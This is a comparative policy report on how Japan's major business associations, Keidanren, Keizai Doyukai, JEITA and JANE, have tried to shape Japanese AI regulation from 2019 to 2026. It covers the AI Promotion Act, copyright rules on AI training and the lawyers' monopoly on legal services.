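# Keidanren, Keizai Doyukai and other Japanese business lobbies compared on AI governance

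## The associations and the rules they try to shape

Japan has several national business associations that send the government proposals on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones are Keidanren, Keizai Doyukai, the electronics association JEITA and the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE). All of them want rules that are workable for companies, but not necessarily the same ones. A company that trains AI models, a bank that buys a chatbot and a film and music group whose works end up in training data face different risks, and Keidanren and JEITA each have several of these kinds of members. Whether Japanese business takes a common position on AI rules depends partly on who belongs to each association and how its members reach agreement.

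### Keidanren and Keizai Doyukai

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, has the broadest membership. Its *Annual Report 2026* gives its membership on 1 April 2026 as 1,580 companies, 150 groups and 33 special members. The groups include national industry associations and regional business organisations. In 2002 Keidanren merged with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation that dealt with wages and unions, so it divides its attention among AI, pay, tax, energy and trade.

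Policy committees prepare Keidanren's proposals. A question about AI could go to the committee on the digital economy, on intellectual property and international standards, on cybersecurity or on the creative industries. Company executives chair the committees. Keidanren (2026) lists Jun Sawada, executive chairman of the telecoms group NTT, as head of the committee on science and technology strategy, for example. The annual report does not specify who approves a finished proposal, but it shows proposals on unrelated subjects coming out on the same day (four on 16 December 2025, from science policy to foreign workers), which suggests that a senior body approves them in batches. Keidanren's vice-chairs come from companies such as Toyota, Fujitsu, Sony and the big banks. A position on AI has to be tolerable to firms that sell it, firms that buy it and firms that own content, which probably favours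 general wording.

Keizai Doyukai, the Japan Association of Corporate Executives, admits individuals rather than companies as members. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Keizai Doyukai*, gives a membership of about 1,400 top executives from some 950 corporations. Its wording dates it to around 2016, 70 years after the association's founding, so the current figures may differ. Doyukai also works through committees. Its *共助資本主義 第6回マルチセクター・ダイアローグのご案内（第3弾）* (2026), an invitation to a forum with non-profit groups, was issued in the names of the four chairs of the committee behind it. The letter is not about AI and does not explain how the wider membership approves a proposal. Because executives join as individuals, a Doyukai paper presumably represents the views of a group of them and does not commit their employers. That would let Doyukai take sharper positions than Keidanren can, but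 it would also make its papers a poor guide to what any one company wants.

### JEITA and JANE

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) represents a sector. Its membership guide, *協会案内 2026-2027* (2026), lists 385 members as of May 2026, 350 of them full members. Most make chips, components, devices or software, but since 2017 companies from any industry have been able to join as full members, and the vice-chairs now include the heads of the travel company JTB and the security company Secom. Members choose which of JEITA's more than 400 committees and working groups to sit on.

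A small part of JEITA's membership settles its opinion on copyright and data. *法務・知的財産部会 活動概要* (2025), the activity report of JEITA's legal and intellectual property division, lists 36 participating firms for the year to March 2025, roughly a tenth of the association. A copyright committee under a Panasonic manager follows the government's deliberations, collects the firms' views and reports to a steering committee, which decides JEITA's opinion. The 36 firms include NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Sony Group, and the Japanese arms of Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Among them are developers, which build AI systems, providers, which offer services based on systems that others have often built, and many ordinary users of AI. Sony is also a rights holder through its film and music businesses. JEITA therefore has to resolve internally much of the dispute that other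 associations conduct in public.

JANE, founded in 2012, is the youngest of the four. Hiroshi Mikitani, founder of the online retailer Rakuten, leads it. JANE's *新経済連盟の紹介*, a short introduction on the Financial Services Agency's website, gives about 540 member companies, from start-ups to large firms. JANE (2023) gave 519 in March 2023 and stated the association's basic principle, "Give more authority to private sector". More than half of its roughly 50 directors and officers are presidents who founded their own companies. The five directors up for reappointment in JANE's *第16期定時社員総会招集ご通知* (2026), the notice for its 2026 general meeting, all come from internet and software businesses: Rakuten, CyberAgent, LIFULL, Sourcenext and CrowdWorks. A members' group on AI met six times in 2025, but the notice does not explain how its discussions become a JANE position. The notice also calls for tax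 cuts and deregulation to attract talent and investment, so JANE probably starts out sceptical of new rules.

Keidanren and JEITA draw senior officers from some of the same companies. Kenichiro Yoshida of Sony, Kei Uruma of Mitsubishi Electric and Yuki Kusumi of Panasonic hold senior posts in both, while NEC's chairman heads JEITA and its president holds office in Keidanren. These shared companies are the documented link between the two associations. It is unclear whether JEITA itself is one of Keidanren's 150 groups, because Keidanren's annual report does not list them and JEITA's guide does not mention such a membership. Matching submissions from Keidanren and JEITA are weaker evidence of broad agreement than they look, since some of the same firms may have shaped both.

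Two specialised bodies also take part in the debate. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents global software firms. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) represents companies across industries as owners and users of patents, copyrights and other intellectual property.

### Soft law and the AI Promotion Act

Most of what these associations try to influence is soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty. Japanese officials have justified preferring soft law by saying that AI could ease labour shortages, that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules could stifle innovation. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that companies comply anyway, because a firm that ignores a guideline risks damaging its reputation, losing government support and facing stricter regulation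 later. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, is more guarded, arguing that guidelines work on large companies that want to avoid accidental harm but often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and that malicious actors ignore them. If that is right, soft law suits companies that have compliance departments and a role in drafting the guidelines, which describes much of the membership of Keidanren and JEITA.

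The guidelines are now backed by a statute, the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which came fully into force on 1 September. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only Article 7 of the law's 28 articles places real duties on companies. It covers developers, providers and firms that only use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in their work. They must *try* to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they *must* cooperate with national and local government measures. Neither duty carries a penalty.

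Article 16 is the firmer provision. It directs the government to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and then to give guidance, advice or information to those involved. If an image generator were producing fake sexual pictures of real people, officials could question the company that runs it, which has a duty to cooperate, and then advise it to change the service, but they could not fine it under this Act. One Asia Lawyers cite press reports that the government has considered publishing company names in some cases, which might hurt a consumer brand more than a modest fine.

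The Act does not rule out future penalties, and it requires the government to review how the law is working. A lower-house committee added a resolution asking for binding measures to be among the options if new risks outgrow existing rules. Such measures would be risk-based, with heavier duties for uses of AI that can do more harm. The committee also told officials to protect trade secrets and avoid overburdening companies.

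Article 13 of the Act calls for a government guideline in line with international norms, and the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, adopted one on 19 December 2025. It has no binding force. It sets five tasks for research bodies and businesses:

- oversight of AI by senior management over a system's whole life;
- transparency, within reason, about where training data came from and about what the system generates;
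- safety, including work on watermarks or other ways of recognising AI output;
- plans for keeping services running after a failure;
- regular communication with the owners of data, and, for developers and providers with large social influence, efforts to work out ways of sharing benefits with them.

The guideline touches on copyright in its second and fifth tasks, which lead towards the Principle Code, the Cabinet Office's draft voluntary code on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI businesses.

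The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary and give companies that develop, provide or use AI more practical detail than the Act, including checklists. The communications and industry ministries published them in April 2024 by merging three earlier sets of guidelines. Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, added coverage of the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of AI that controls robots and other machines.

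The AI Basic Plan sets out the government's programme under the Act. The draft of the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, a goal that no business association would oppose. It also promised work on civil liability for AI accidents and on payment to content owners, issues on which the associations' members have differing interests. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. The second plan commits the government to active and continuous review of its AI rules, including the Act. The government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being, so associations can raise rejected proposals again at the next revision.

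### Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, the rule with the most money at stake, predates all of these documents. In force since January 2019, it allows anyone to use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. The article lists data analysis as one such purpose. Yoshinaga counts the reform that produced it among the changes that made it easier to develop and train AI models in Japan.

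The article ordinarily lets a developer copy millions of public web pages, commercially or not, to teach a language model how Japanese sentences fit together. This is permitted because nobody reads the copies for information or pleasure. The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and the way it is used. For example, if a publisher sells a database of articles arranged for machine analysis, the exception does not cover a developer that copies it for training without paying, because the developer is taking the product the publisher sells. The exception also does not cover copying works to make a model reproduce what they express, because enjoyment of the works is then one of the purposes.

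Article 30-4 deals with copying for training. An output that closely resembles an existing work and draws on it can still infringe under the ordinary rules. The article also doesn't entitle rights holders to learn whether a developer used their works, and without that knowledge the limit is hard to enforce. An association that supports Article 30-4 as it stands can therefore still ask for transparency, or it can treat any new transparency duty as a way of weakening the article.

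### How an association gets heard

Public comment is the most open route. A ministry publishes a draft and a deadline, and anyone may reply. JANE's meeting notice lists 14 such comments for 2025, on subjects ranging from online medicine sales to climate policy, including three on the government's AI policy documents. JEITA's legal division filed four in the year to March 2025, including one on competition in generative AI. Because comments are dated texts, they are the best record of what an association asked for. But they can come late in the drafting. JANE sent its comment on the December 2025 guideline eight days before the government adopted it, having commented on the outline two weeks earlier.

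A hearing usually comes sooner and allows questions. The association presents its case to a government panel or a party's policy group, and the minutes may show where members objected. Association leaders also have private access. Mikitani met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba in March 2025 and spoke at the Digital Agency's council on digital society in April. Keidanren delivers proposals to ministers in person and publishes its own assessment of the main parties' policies.

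An association gets closest to the drafting of rules through seats on government councils. Keidanren's chairs have often sat on the main economic councils, and JEITA sends members to government panels and sent an observer to a closed industry-ministry group on contracts for AI use. Individual companies get seats too. Yoshinaga notes that the commission behind the AI Guidelines for Business included large technology firms and start-ups alongside academics, lawyers and civil-society groups. Yoshinaga also notes that firms that help write a guideline implicitly commit to following it.

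Using these routes does not prove that an association influenced policy. Keidanren reports that the government included much of its 2025 proposal on science and innovation policy in the national plan, but ministries may have already wanted the same things, and other groups may have asked for them. The evidence would be stronger if an association had objected to a draft and the final text had changed to meet that objection.

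## 2019 to early 2024: first positions on regulation, generative AI and copyright

The associations wrote about AI well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mostly about how to get companies to use it. Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) set out five principles and a five-level scale for judging how ready a company's managers, specialists, staff and data systems were for AI. On liability, it stressed contracts between the parties and better insurance, and left legal frameworks for companies to explore with the government and users. The strategy's outline does not mention copyright, although Article 30-4 had come into force seven weeks earlier.

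The other early papers had a similar emphasis. JEITA's *SDGs・Society 5.0 実現のための人工知能の社会実装に向けて* (2018) began from the idea that AI exists for society and that people should use it actively. JANE asked for legislation in April 2020, but to speed AI up. Its proposals included a new law on data use and a target of around ¥100 trillion for the AI industry.

### Keidanren and the EU's AI law

The EU's plans for an AI law led Keidanren to take positions on the details of regulation. In 2020 the European Commission was weighing several options, from encouraging voluntary measures to binding rules for every AI application. Keidanren's *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) favoured industry-led soft law where existing rules did not apply, with a joint public-private scheme to assess what companies did. Keidanren thought it too early to define high-risk AI. It wanted AI in medical equipment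 to stay under the rules for medical equipment, and it saw no reason to burden software that only tunes a production line or saves energy. It welcomed the prospect of legal certainty and a single framework that would lower compliance costs, so it did not reject legislation altogether.

The European Commission proposed binding rules, with bans on some uses of AI and heavy duties for high-risk systems. Keidanren's *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act*, written in 2021, went through the proposal article by article. Its main complaint was that companies could not tell where the categories of prohibited and high-risk AI ended. For example, it was unclear whether a baby monitor with an AI camera was a "safety component", who would decide that, and whether a shop's system for measuring customer flow counted as remote biometric identification even though it identifies nobody.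 Keidanren did not object to a risk-based approach, but it wanted narrower categories and duties that depended on the individual use.

Keidanren asked for precise definitions, worked examples and a public database of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. It also asked the EU to limit several duties to what each company could foresee, because some companies can foresee more than others. The second request is hard to reconcile with the first because it would make the duties less precise. Two providers of similar systems could then owe their customers different warnings.

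Keidanren also opposed giving regulators access to source code, citing the Japan-EU trade agreement. It opposed rules that applied only to providers. If a customer ignored a provider's warning against a misuse, Keidanren wanted the customer to be responsible. It repeated this argument about providers in both of its 2023 papers on generative AI.

### Three responses to ChatGPT

Doyukai responded first and most briefly. On 25 April 2023 Kengo Sakurada, its chair at the time, submitted an opinion, *第17回新しい資本主義実現会議にあたっての意見*, to the government's council on a "new form of capitalism". It contains two short paragraphs on AI, followed by comments on business finance, stock options and the publication of company heads' home addresses. Sakurada (2023) argued that regulation should be minimal because growth comes from the free ideas of companies and researchers. In his view, the state should not lightly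 restrict the development or use of AI, and should regulate only uses with socially undesirable intent.

Sakurada also asked for a published survey of how private companies were using AI. The public could then debate which purposes were unacceptable, and companies could copy each other's good ideas. The request was unusual for a business association because it would have companies disclose their own use of AI. The opinion does not specify whether companies would have to answer or whether the results would name them.

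Keidanren followed on 9 June with *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023), written by a task force under its digital economy committee. Keidanren called for "guardrails" for generative AI and wanted the whole AI ecosystem, including end users, to share the effort. It gave most of the detail on 17 October in *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023), where it accepted that uses of AI affecting human life, human rights or the foundations of society need appropriate regulation, while other uses should be free of excessive restrictions. It wanted clear responsibilities for developers, providers and users, and preferred to rely on voluntary efforts, social norms, market forces and soft law as well as legislation. It also wanted government guidelines to be specific enough for companies to know in advance what to do.

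In the October paper, Keidanren also asked for consistency with other countries. It worried that Japan's rules might diverge from theirs, which would be expensive for companies that operate in many markets. But it also worried that other countries might restrict AI excessively, so it wanted Japan to help write the international rules rather than copy whatever others adopted, partly through the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on generative AI. It also wanted Japan to resist foreign governments' demands for Japanese companies' data, algorithms and models.

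JEITA published two documents on 1 December. The first, *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), revised the 2018 recommendation. It recommended that developers improve accuracy and attend to ethics, that providers inform and monitor users, and that users check results and respect other people's rights. JEITA was open to new legislation where existing laws and guidelines could not deal with a problem, provided the law could adapt as AI changed. It also suggested separate guidelines for each industry because the risks differ by use.

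The second document, a declaration of action by JEITA (2023), turned the recommendation into actions for JEITA and its members. Members would set up their own AI governance, fulfil the responsibilities of their roles, help the government prepare its guidelines for AI businesses and teach AI ethics to their staff. The attached evidence consists largely of links to things members were already doing, such as Toshiba's statement on AI governance and Murata's trial of an internal service built on ChatGPT. It therefore shows what large electronics firms were willing to publicise more than what the declaration made them do. The declaration has no deadlines, measurable targets or procedure for members that fall short. JEITA had updated it five times by March 2025, mostly to add links and examples.

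### Regulating a use and sharing duties

Doyukai wanted rules on the use of AI, while Keidanren and JEITA put more weight on dividing duties along the supply chain. Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants places women below equally qualified men. One company trained the language model, a second used it to build the tool, and a third bought the tool to fill its vacancies.

A rule on use would apply to hiring and bar the employer from rejecting people because of such rankings, whether they come from a language model, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager. The developer would have no special duties, because the same model can also draft emails and summarise reports. The rule is simple and doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, but it puts the burden on the employer, who probably knows least about why the tool ranks people as it does.

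If duties were shared, the developer would test the model for bias and explain its known weaknesses. The provider would test the finished tool on job applications, tell the employer about its limits and watch for problems after the sale. The employer would check the rankings before acting on them. The companies best placed to find the fault would then be partly responsible for finding it. But each might assume another had done the checking, and the developer might have to prepare for thousands of uses it cannot foresee.

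Sakurada's wording leaves another gap because it would restrict only uses with a bad *intent*. The employer in this example may have wanted only to find good candidates. In that case his proposal, read literally, would add no rule for the tool, though employment law might still apply. The passage is short, and he may not have meant the word so strictly.

Keidanren's October paper combines the two approaches by accepting regulation of uses that affect human rights and dividing responsibility among everyone involved. The shared duties need not be legal ones, since Keidanren expected voluntary measures to cover much of what was needed. Sharing responsibility was also attractive to providers. Keidanren thought the EU's proposal, the main alternative it had in mind, placed too much responsibility on them, and sharing would move some of it to their customers.

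### Keidanren and JEITA on Article 30-4

Sakurada's opinion does not mention copyright, and a web search found no Doyukai statement on AI and copyright. Doyukai's view in this period of Article 30-4, which lets developers copy works for data analysis without permission within limits, is therefore unknown. Keidanren and JEITA both addressed the article at length and disagreed more than their similar language on governance would suggest.

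In June 2023 Keidanren described the article and its limit, but left open what rules, including soft law, would suit Japan. By October it wanted the government to take account of the special features of generative AI and clarify how the article applied, with more examples and precedents. It did not ask for an amendment or rule one out. If the government let rights holders opt out of training, Keidanren asked only that the limits and burdens on companies using the works not be excessive.

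Keidanren also proposed looking into a system that would return appropriate profits to rights holders in line with the actual use of training data, as far as the technology allowed. Japanese games, anime and manga sell around the world, and Keidanren feared that without such a system others would use this content freely while Japan lost income and competitiveness. It admitted that Japan's finely divided content rights would make it hard to bring all the owners together.

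JEITA was much firmer on 1 November 2023, when its legal and intellectual property division answered questions from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat. It said Article 30-4 needed no amendment. It argued that Japanese companies are so anxious to obey the law that legal doubt stops them from trying new technology, and that parliament had passed the article to remove that doubt. It added that the worries about generative AI came from content and media, and that a factory or logistics company training a model on its own know-how would seldom face them.

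JEITA opposed five possible legal duties:

- **Disclosure of training data.** The choice of data is a competitive secret, JEITA argued, and nobody can give an accurate, current summary of the open web. It accepted that transparency mattered but expected the market to bring it about.
- **Labels on AI output.** Companies should decide for themselves in response to what consumers want.
- **A statutory opt-out framework.** A heavy duty could leave the market to the few companies able to meet it, and removing a work from a model after training is difficult.
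- **Filters against similar output.** Output that resembles an existing work does not always infringe copyright, and how well filters work depends on the type of content and AI.
- **Compensation for training.** Uses that Article 30-4 allows do not harm the owner's normal interests, so no payment is due. A levy would also be unworkable, because nobody could identify all the works and owners and divide the money fairly.

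JEITA welcomed data sets that rights holders prepare for machine learning, and it hoped that developers and rights holders would discuss how to make them useful. It differed from Keidanren on whether rights holders should receive anything for uses that the law already permits. The format may explain part of this difference, since JEITA was answering pointed questions and Keidanren was writing a general strategy. Membership probably matters too, since Keidanren has to satisfy a wider range of businesses than the firms behind JEITA's copyright opinions.

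JEITA made the same case abroad, telling the US Copyright Office on 26 October 2023 that training should not require the owner's consent, whether or not the purpose was commercial. It recommended an environment like Japan's and advised against the summaries of copyrighted training data that the EU planned to require. The international consistency it sought meant other countries moving towards Article 30-4.

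### The guidance on AI and copyright

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, chose to clarify the law without amending it. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* explains that an expert council began work in July 2023 because the Agency did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate. This approach was close to what Keidanren would ask for that October, and it left Article 30-4 intact, as JEITA wanted. According to the National Law Review's *Japan’s New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024), the draft guidelines of 23 January 2024 drew nearly 25,000 comments.

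JEITA sent twelve comments of its own on 9 February. It praised the effort but called the process hasty, because discussion had lasted about six months and companies had little more than two working weeks to analyse a difficult 37-page text. It strongly agreed with one principle in the draft, that output similar to a work used in training does not by itself prove that the training was unlawful. In most of its other comments, JEITA tried to stop exceptions from weakening that principle.

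One dispute was about websites that block crawlers, the automated programs that collect training data. The draft suggested that such a block, along with other facts, could show that the owner planned to sell a database for analysis. Bypassing the block to copy that database for training would then fall outside Article 30-4. JEITA replied that the database might not exist yet, and that websites have long blocked crawlers for other reasons, such as reducing server load. An owner who blocked only some AI crawlers might even be content for the rest to collect training data.

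JANE (2024) welcomed the same part of the draft for encouraging AI developers to respect robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not visit. It believed that most developers already did so. JANE rated the draft highly overall and asked the government to go further by helping to build a market in licences for training data. Several of its members run large websites and may want to control who copies them, though JANE did not give that as a reason.

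JANE and JEITA also both found the line between an artist's style and creative expression too vague for companies to apply. Copyright protects only the latter. Both disliked the draft's treatment of reliance, the requirement that an infringing output must draw on the earlier work. Under the draft, reliance would normally be presumed if a model had trained on a work and produced something similar, even if the user had never seen the original. JANE warned that this would discourage users, who seldom know what is in the training data, and might push developers into disclosing all of it.

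JEITA and Keidanren also differed on who should be responsible for infringing output. JEITA wanted the guidance to state that the user is responsible first, because the prompt largely determines the output. It feared that the draft would make providers liable whenever they lacked technical filters against similar works. In its October paper, Keidanren had called for conditions in which users did not bear the risk of infringement and providers did not bear all of it. A company that uses an image generator for its advertisements would be better off under Keidanren's approach.

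The final guidance, dated 15 March 2024, settled the government's reading of several points. The guidance confirmed that Article 30-4 covers copying for AI training, but not further training meant to make a model output the creative expression in its training works. The university IT association AXIES lists a related case, in which a system retrieves existing works and feeds them to a model in order to generate something similar. A summary of the guidance, *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, adds three conclusions:

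- Article 30-4 does not apply to copying that conflicts with the present or *future* market for a database arranged for analysis.
- A company that knowingly trains on pirated copies is more likely to be held responsible for infringement.
- When an output resembles a work used in training, reliance may be presumed.

JEITA had objected to the draft's handling of all three subjects, but the final text kept the main conclusions. It starts from the premise that responsibility belongs to the person who uses AI as a tool, which is close to JEITA's view, though JEITA's comment may not be the reason. The evidence of JANE's influence is slightly clearer. JANE had found a footnote on the purpose of enjoyment ambiguous and suggested extra wording. The final footnote does not use that wording, but a new clause explains why a developer's wish to enjoy a model's output does not take the training outside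 Article 30-4.

The guidance does not bind courts. It describes itself as the subcommittee's view at the time of publication, and the Software Information Center (SOFTIC) reports that the Agency called it a refinement of how to interpret existing law. Because it only interpreted the law, the guidance could not give rights holders the share of profits that Keidanren had proposed, or impose the disclosure duties that JEITA opposed. On 31 July 2024, the Agency followed it with a checklist of practical advice organised by each party's role.

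## 2024 to 2026: the AI Promotion Act and how the associations coordinate

In April 2024, a month after the copyright guidance came out, two large companies, NTT and the newspaper group Yomiuri, asked for legislation on AI. Their *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* starts from the premise that people cannot fully control generative AI. The companies worried most about the attention economy, in which online services compete for people's time. They feared that generative AI would fill these services with convincing falsehoods until people stopped trusting one another and had little incentive to produce reliable information. They wanted enforceable laws that tightly restrict generative AI in elections and security.

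NTT and Yomiuri were closer to the associations on other uses. They accepted that legislation takes time and wanted soft law in the meantime, with government and industry sharing the work of regulation. They also suggested that companies dealing directly with users should reduce and absorb the risks of generative AI, whereas Keidanren had wanted customers to be responsible for misuse that a provider had warned them against.

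Large companies therefore did not all agree, but they differed less than it seems, because Keidanren had accepted in 2023 that uses of AI affecting the foundations of society need appropriate regulation. NTT and Yomiuri named two such uses and wanted the laws "without hesitation". Yomiuri also has interests that most Keidanren members lack, since it owns copyright and sells the kind of information the proposal is meant to protect.

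### From guidelines to a law

The government was not then working on a law specific to AI. In July 2024 it set up a study group to consider whether Japan needed one. The group's interim report of 4 February 2025 cites an international survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In the same survey, 77% thought AI needed regulation.

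The study group considered a law without penalties, as well as guidelines and laws with penalties. It thought a statutory duty would put some pressure on companies, including foreign ones. Like JEITA in 2023, it worried that legal caution would keep Japanese companies from developing new services.

It concluded that regulation should be limited to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily. It still called for legislation to give a central body clear authority to ask ministries for cooperation, and to give the government a legal basis for asking companies at home and abroad for information. Both ideas went into the AI Promotion Act.

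Keidanren, the Software Association and the Japan Deep Learning Association all had seats in the study group. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of the meeting that discussed the draft report, lists Miho Naganuma both as head of a Keidanren working group on international strategy and as an employee of NEC. The minutes don't name who made each comment, so we can't tell which were Naganuma's. One member argued that penalties at this first stage would make everyone fixate on the details of each duty. Another reported that industry was most interested in the rules on reporting incidents.

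### What JEITA and JANE asked for

The government took comments on the draft report for about four weeks, until 23 January 2025. In its summary, the Cabinet Office counted 4,217 comments from individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, including JEITA, JANE and the BSA but not Keidanren or Doyukai. Keidanren may have felt that its seat made a comment unnecessary. A year later, Keidanren's presentation of its main generative AI proposals to a government working group included nothing on the Act.

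JANE sent the fuller set of comments available, *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書*, which misprints its year as 2024. The association asked for soft law and as little binding law as possible. It wanted the law to rely on duties without penalties, since penalties might discourage research. But it supported government investigations of companies, which it thought necessary for dealing with bad actors. Its members feared losing business to foreign competitors that ignored the rules.

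Several of JANE's requests were about predictability. It wanted AI credit scoring kept out of the new law because existing laws on lending and instalment sales already covered it. It asked the government to take the lead in building a public consensus on which uses of AI are inappropriate, and to protect companies from unintended legal liability until there was one. It was wary of a certification scheme unique to Japan, since earlier schemes had raised costs and kept start-ups out. But it asked the government to consider a duty to tell consumers when a service uses AI.

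JEITA also wanted to start from existing laws. It wanted any new legislation to concentrate on risks that no major law yet covered, such as people losing control of a future AI with human-level abilities. Before regulating anything, the government should explain why voluntary efforts would not be enough, JEITA argued. It also asked for defined levels of risk, with simpler safety checks for low-risk uses, so that a marketing tool would not have to meet the same standard as a medical device.

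One of JEITA's comments seems to reflect its foreign-owned members. The draft described Japanese companies as especially law-abiding. JEITA objected that this could imply foreign companies had lower ethical standards, and said that many had higher ones.

The government changed little in response to the associations. It accepted JEITA's suggestion to mention scientific discovery and human creativity among AI's benefits. It also promised a revision in reply to JANE's call for minimal binding law and a similar comment from Salesforce, but did not specify the change. It only noted most of their other comments. The Act has no penalties, as JANE wished, but the draft was already moving toward a law without penalties before JANE commented.

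Individuals had a clearer effect. Many asked for penalties and compulsory disclosure of training data. The government adopted neither, but it added that its planned guideline should consider ways to reduce harmful output and support suitable transparency about training data. Those additions helped lead to the guideline's task on transparency, which JANE later tried to narrow.

### The guideline and the Basic Plan

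The consultations became much shorter once the Act was in force. The government allowed about a week for comments on the outlines of the Basic Plan and the guideline in November 2025 and on the draft guideline in December, and less than a week for comments on the revised plan in June 2026. JANE complained each time and asked for about a month. It accepted that these consultations were voluntary and had no legal minimum length, but argued that an association could not collect its members' views so quickly.

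The complaint is reasonable, particularly for a policy that depends on companies' cooperation. JANE added in its December comments that the government had not shown how comments on the outline had changed the draft. One footnote in the draft referred only to a planned web page, which left nothing to assess. Short deadlines probably also favour organisations that sit on a panel and see the ideas earlier.

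JANE supported the guideline's voluntary approach but wanted more precise and lighter duties. The outline asked companies to show "consideration" for data owners, and in its November comments JANE asked for a duty companies could act on, such as providing information within reason. In December it proposed lighter duties for providers than for developers, because it assumed that developers are fairly large while many providers are small and control only part of the system they sell. It also questioned whether a new passage on watermarks should be adopted after such a short consultation. The final guideline kept watermarks and still asked both influential developers and influential providers to work on sharing benefits with data owners.

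On industrial policy, JANE wanted the Basic Plan to express more alarm about Japan's position. It thought competing across all of basic AI technology was unrealistic and preferred that Japan adapt existing models and combine AI with strong industries such as robotics. Mikitani argued similarly in a May 2026 paper for a Digital Agency council, which asked the government to keep supporting Japanese AI built on foreign open-source models. He signed it for both Rakuten and JANE, so the company and the association shared a position, at least on this subject.

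JANE went further in its June 2026 comments, asking the government to reduce or waive the liability of companies that follow its guidelines. It argued that companies otherwise have no incentive to comply with soft law. That argument conflicts with Yoshinaga's view that companies comply to protect their reputation and avoid stricter rules.

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books a customer on the wrong flight. Under JANE's proposal, the agency would owe less if it had followed the guidelines on testing and human supervision. Companies would have a stronger reason to test their systems and could predict their costs better. But the customer might bear more of the loss, and companies might aim to satisfy a checklist instead of preventing mistakes. Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they help write the guidelines that would protect them.

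The revised plan's continuous review of AI rules could make them stricter, since the draft justified the review by the growing risks from more capable AI. JANE asked that the review also cover excessive regulation and include wide consultation with industry.

Keidanren treated the subject as a matter of industrial strategy. Its *科学技術立国戦略* (2026), published on 11 May, does not mention the Act. For AI-equipped robots, Keidanren wants a review of rules that assume a human is doing the work, and "guardrail" rules that list what is prohibited. A care home could then use a robot to lift patients unless a rule forbade it, without waiting for a rule that allowed it. This would speed up adoption, but regulators would have to foresee the dangerous uses or accept some accidents before banning those uses.

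Keidanren already used the word "guardrails" for generative AI in 2023, when it left the form of the rules fairly open. The 2026 strategy is more definite about rules, at least for robots. It also raises questions about biased hiring, responsibility for medical errors and the meaning of work in an automated factory, but does not propose AI rules to address them.

A brief search found no Doyukai proposal on the Act, the guideline or the Basic Plan, though one may exist. *科学技術立国として再興するために*, which Doyukai published in May 2025, is about supporting and employing people with doctorates. It recommends courses that combine AI with the liberal arts and does not discuss AI regulation.

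### The lawyers' monopoly

Keidanren and JANE both want to loosen Article 72 of the Attorney Act, which bars anyone but lawyers from handling legal matters for payment. In August 2023 the Justice Ministry issued a guideline on how the article applies to AI contract services. Under the guideline, a tool can point out where a contract departs from a template, but one that rewrites the contract to suit the history and purpose of a particular deal may break the law. In August 2025 the ministry added that even a service that answers questions with summaries of articles on labour issues might break it.

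Keidanren raised AI contract work in its regulatory reform requests of September 2025 and presented its case to the government working group on 9 January 2026. It wanted AI to rewrite contracts automatically, with a company's legal staff making the final check. It gave the example of a firm whose 20 legal staff spend 8,000 hours a year reviewing 4,000 contracts, and expected AI to save half of that time. It estimated that AI could do a tenth of the work of about 50,000 legal staff nationwide. Keidanren called this estimate bold, and the tenth matches the share of total legal work that AI would save at that one firm.

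JANE mentioned the problem in its November 2025 comments and set out its demands in a filing of 10 March 2026, after the government asked which rules were obstructing AI. Its first demand was that the ministry withdraw or revise the guideline. It then suggested a special exemption from Article 72 and, in the long run, a law stating that supplying software does not count as practising law. JANE argued that the article dates from 1949, has roots in a 1933 law against unqualified people meddling in disputes, and was never meant for software.

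Both associations argue that the present rule may push people towards less reliable tools, and this is one of their better arguments. Anyone can ask a general chatbot to rewrite a contract, and it may give a confident but wrong answer. A company that builds a more careful tool for legal work faces the legal risk because its tool is specialised. But this doesn't show that the specialised tools are safe enough, and customers may trust them more because they are sold as legal services.

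Their proposals differ mainly in the safeguards:

| | Keidanren, January 2026 | JANE, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Companies' legal departments | Companies of all sizes, and individuals |
| Possible safeguards | Companies must be able to assess the output; lawyers supervise development | Clear warnings that AI can be wrong; users make the final decision |
| Legal change | Allow automatic rewriting and specify which other legal tasks AI may do | Revise the guideline, then create an exemption, then legislate |

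Keidanren's safeguards suit a large company with lawyers or experienced legal staff. A shop owner without a legal department could not easily check a rewritten lease, but under JANE's plan that person would receive a warning and bear the responsibility. JANE also argued that professional supervision, review or certification is technically difficult for generative AI. This objection applies directly to one of the safeguards Keidanren had offered two months earlier, though JANE did not mention Keidanren.

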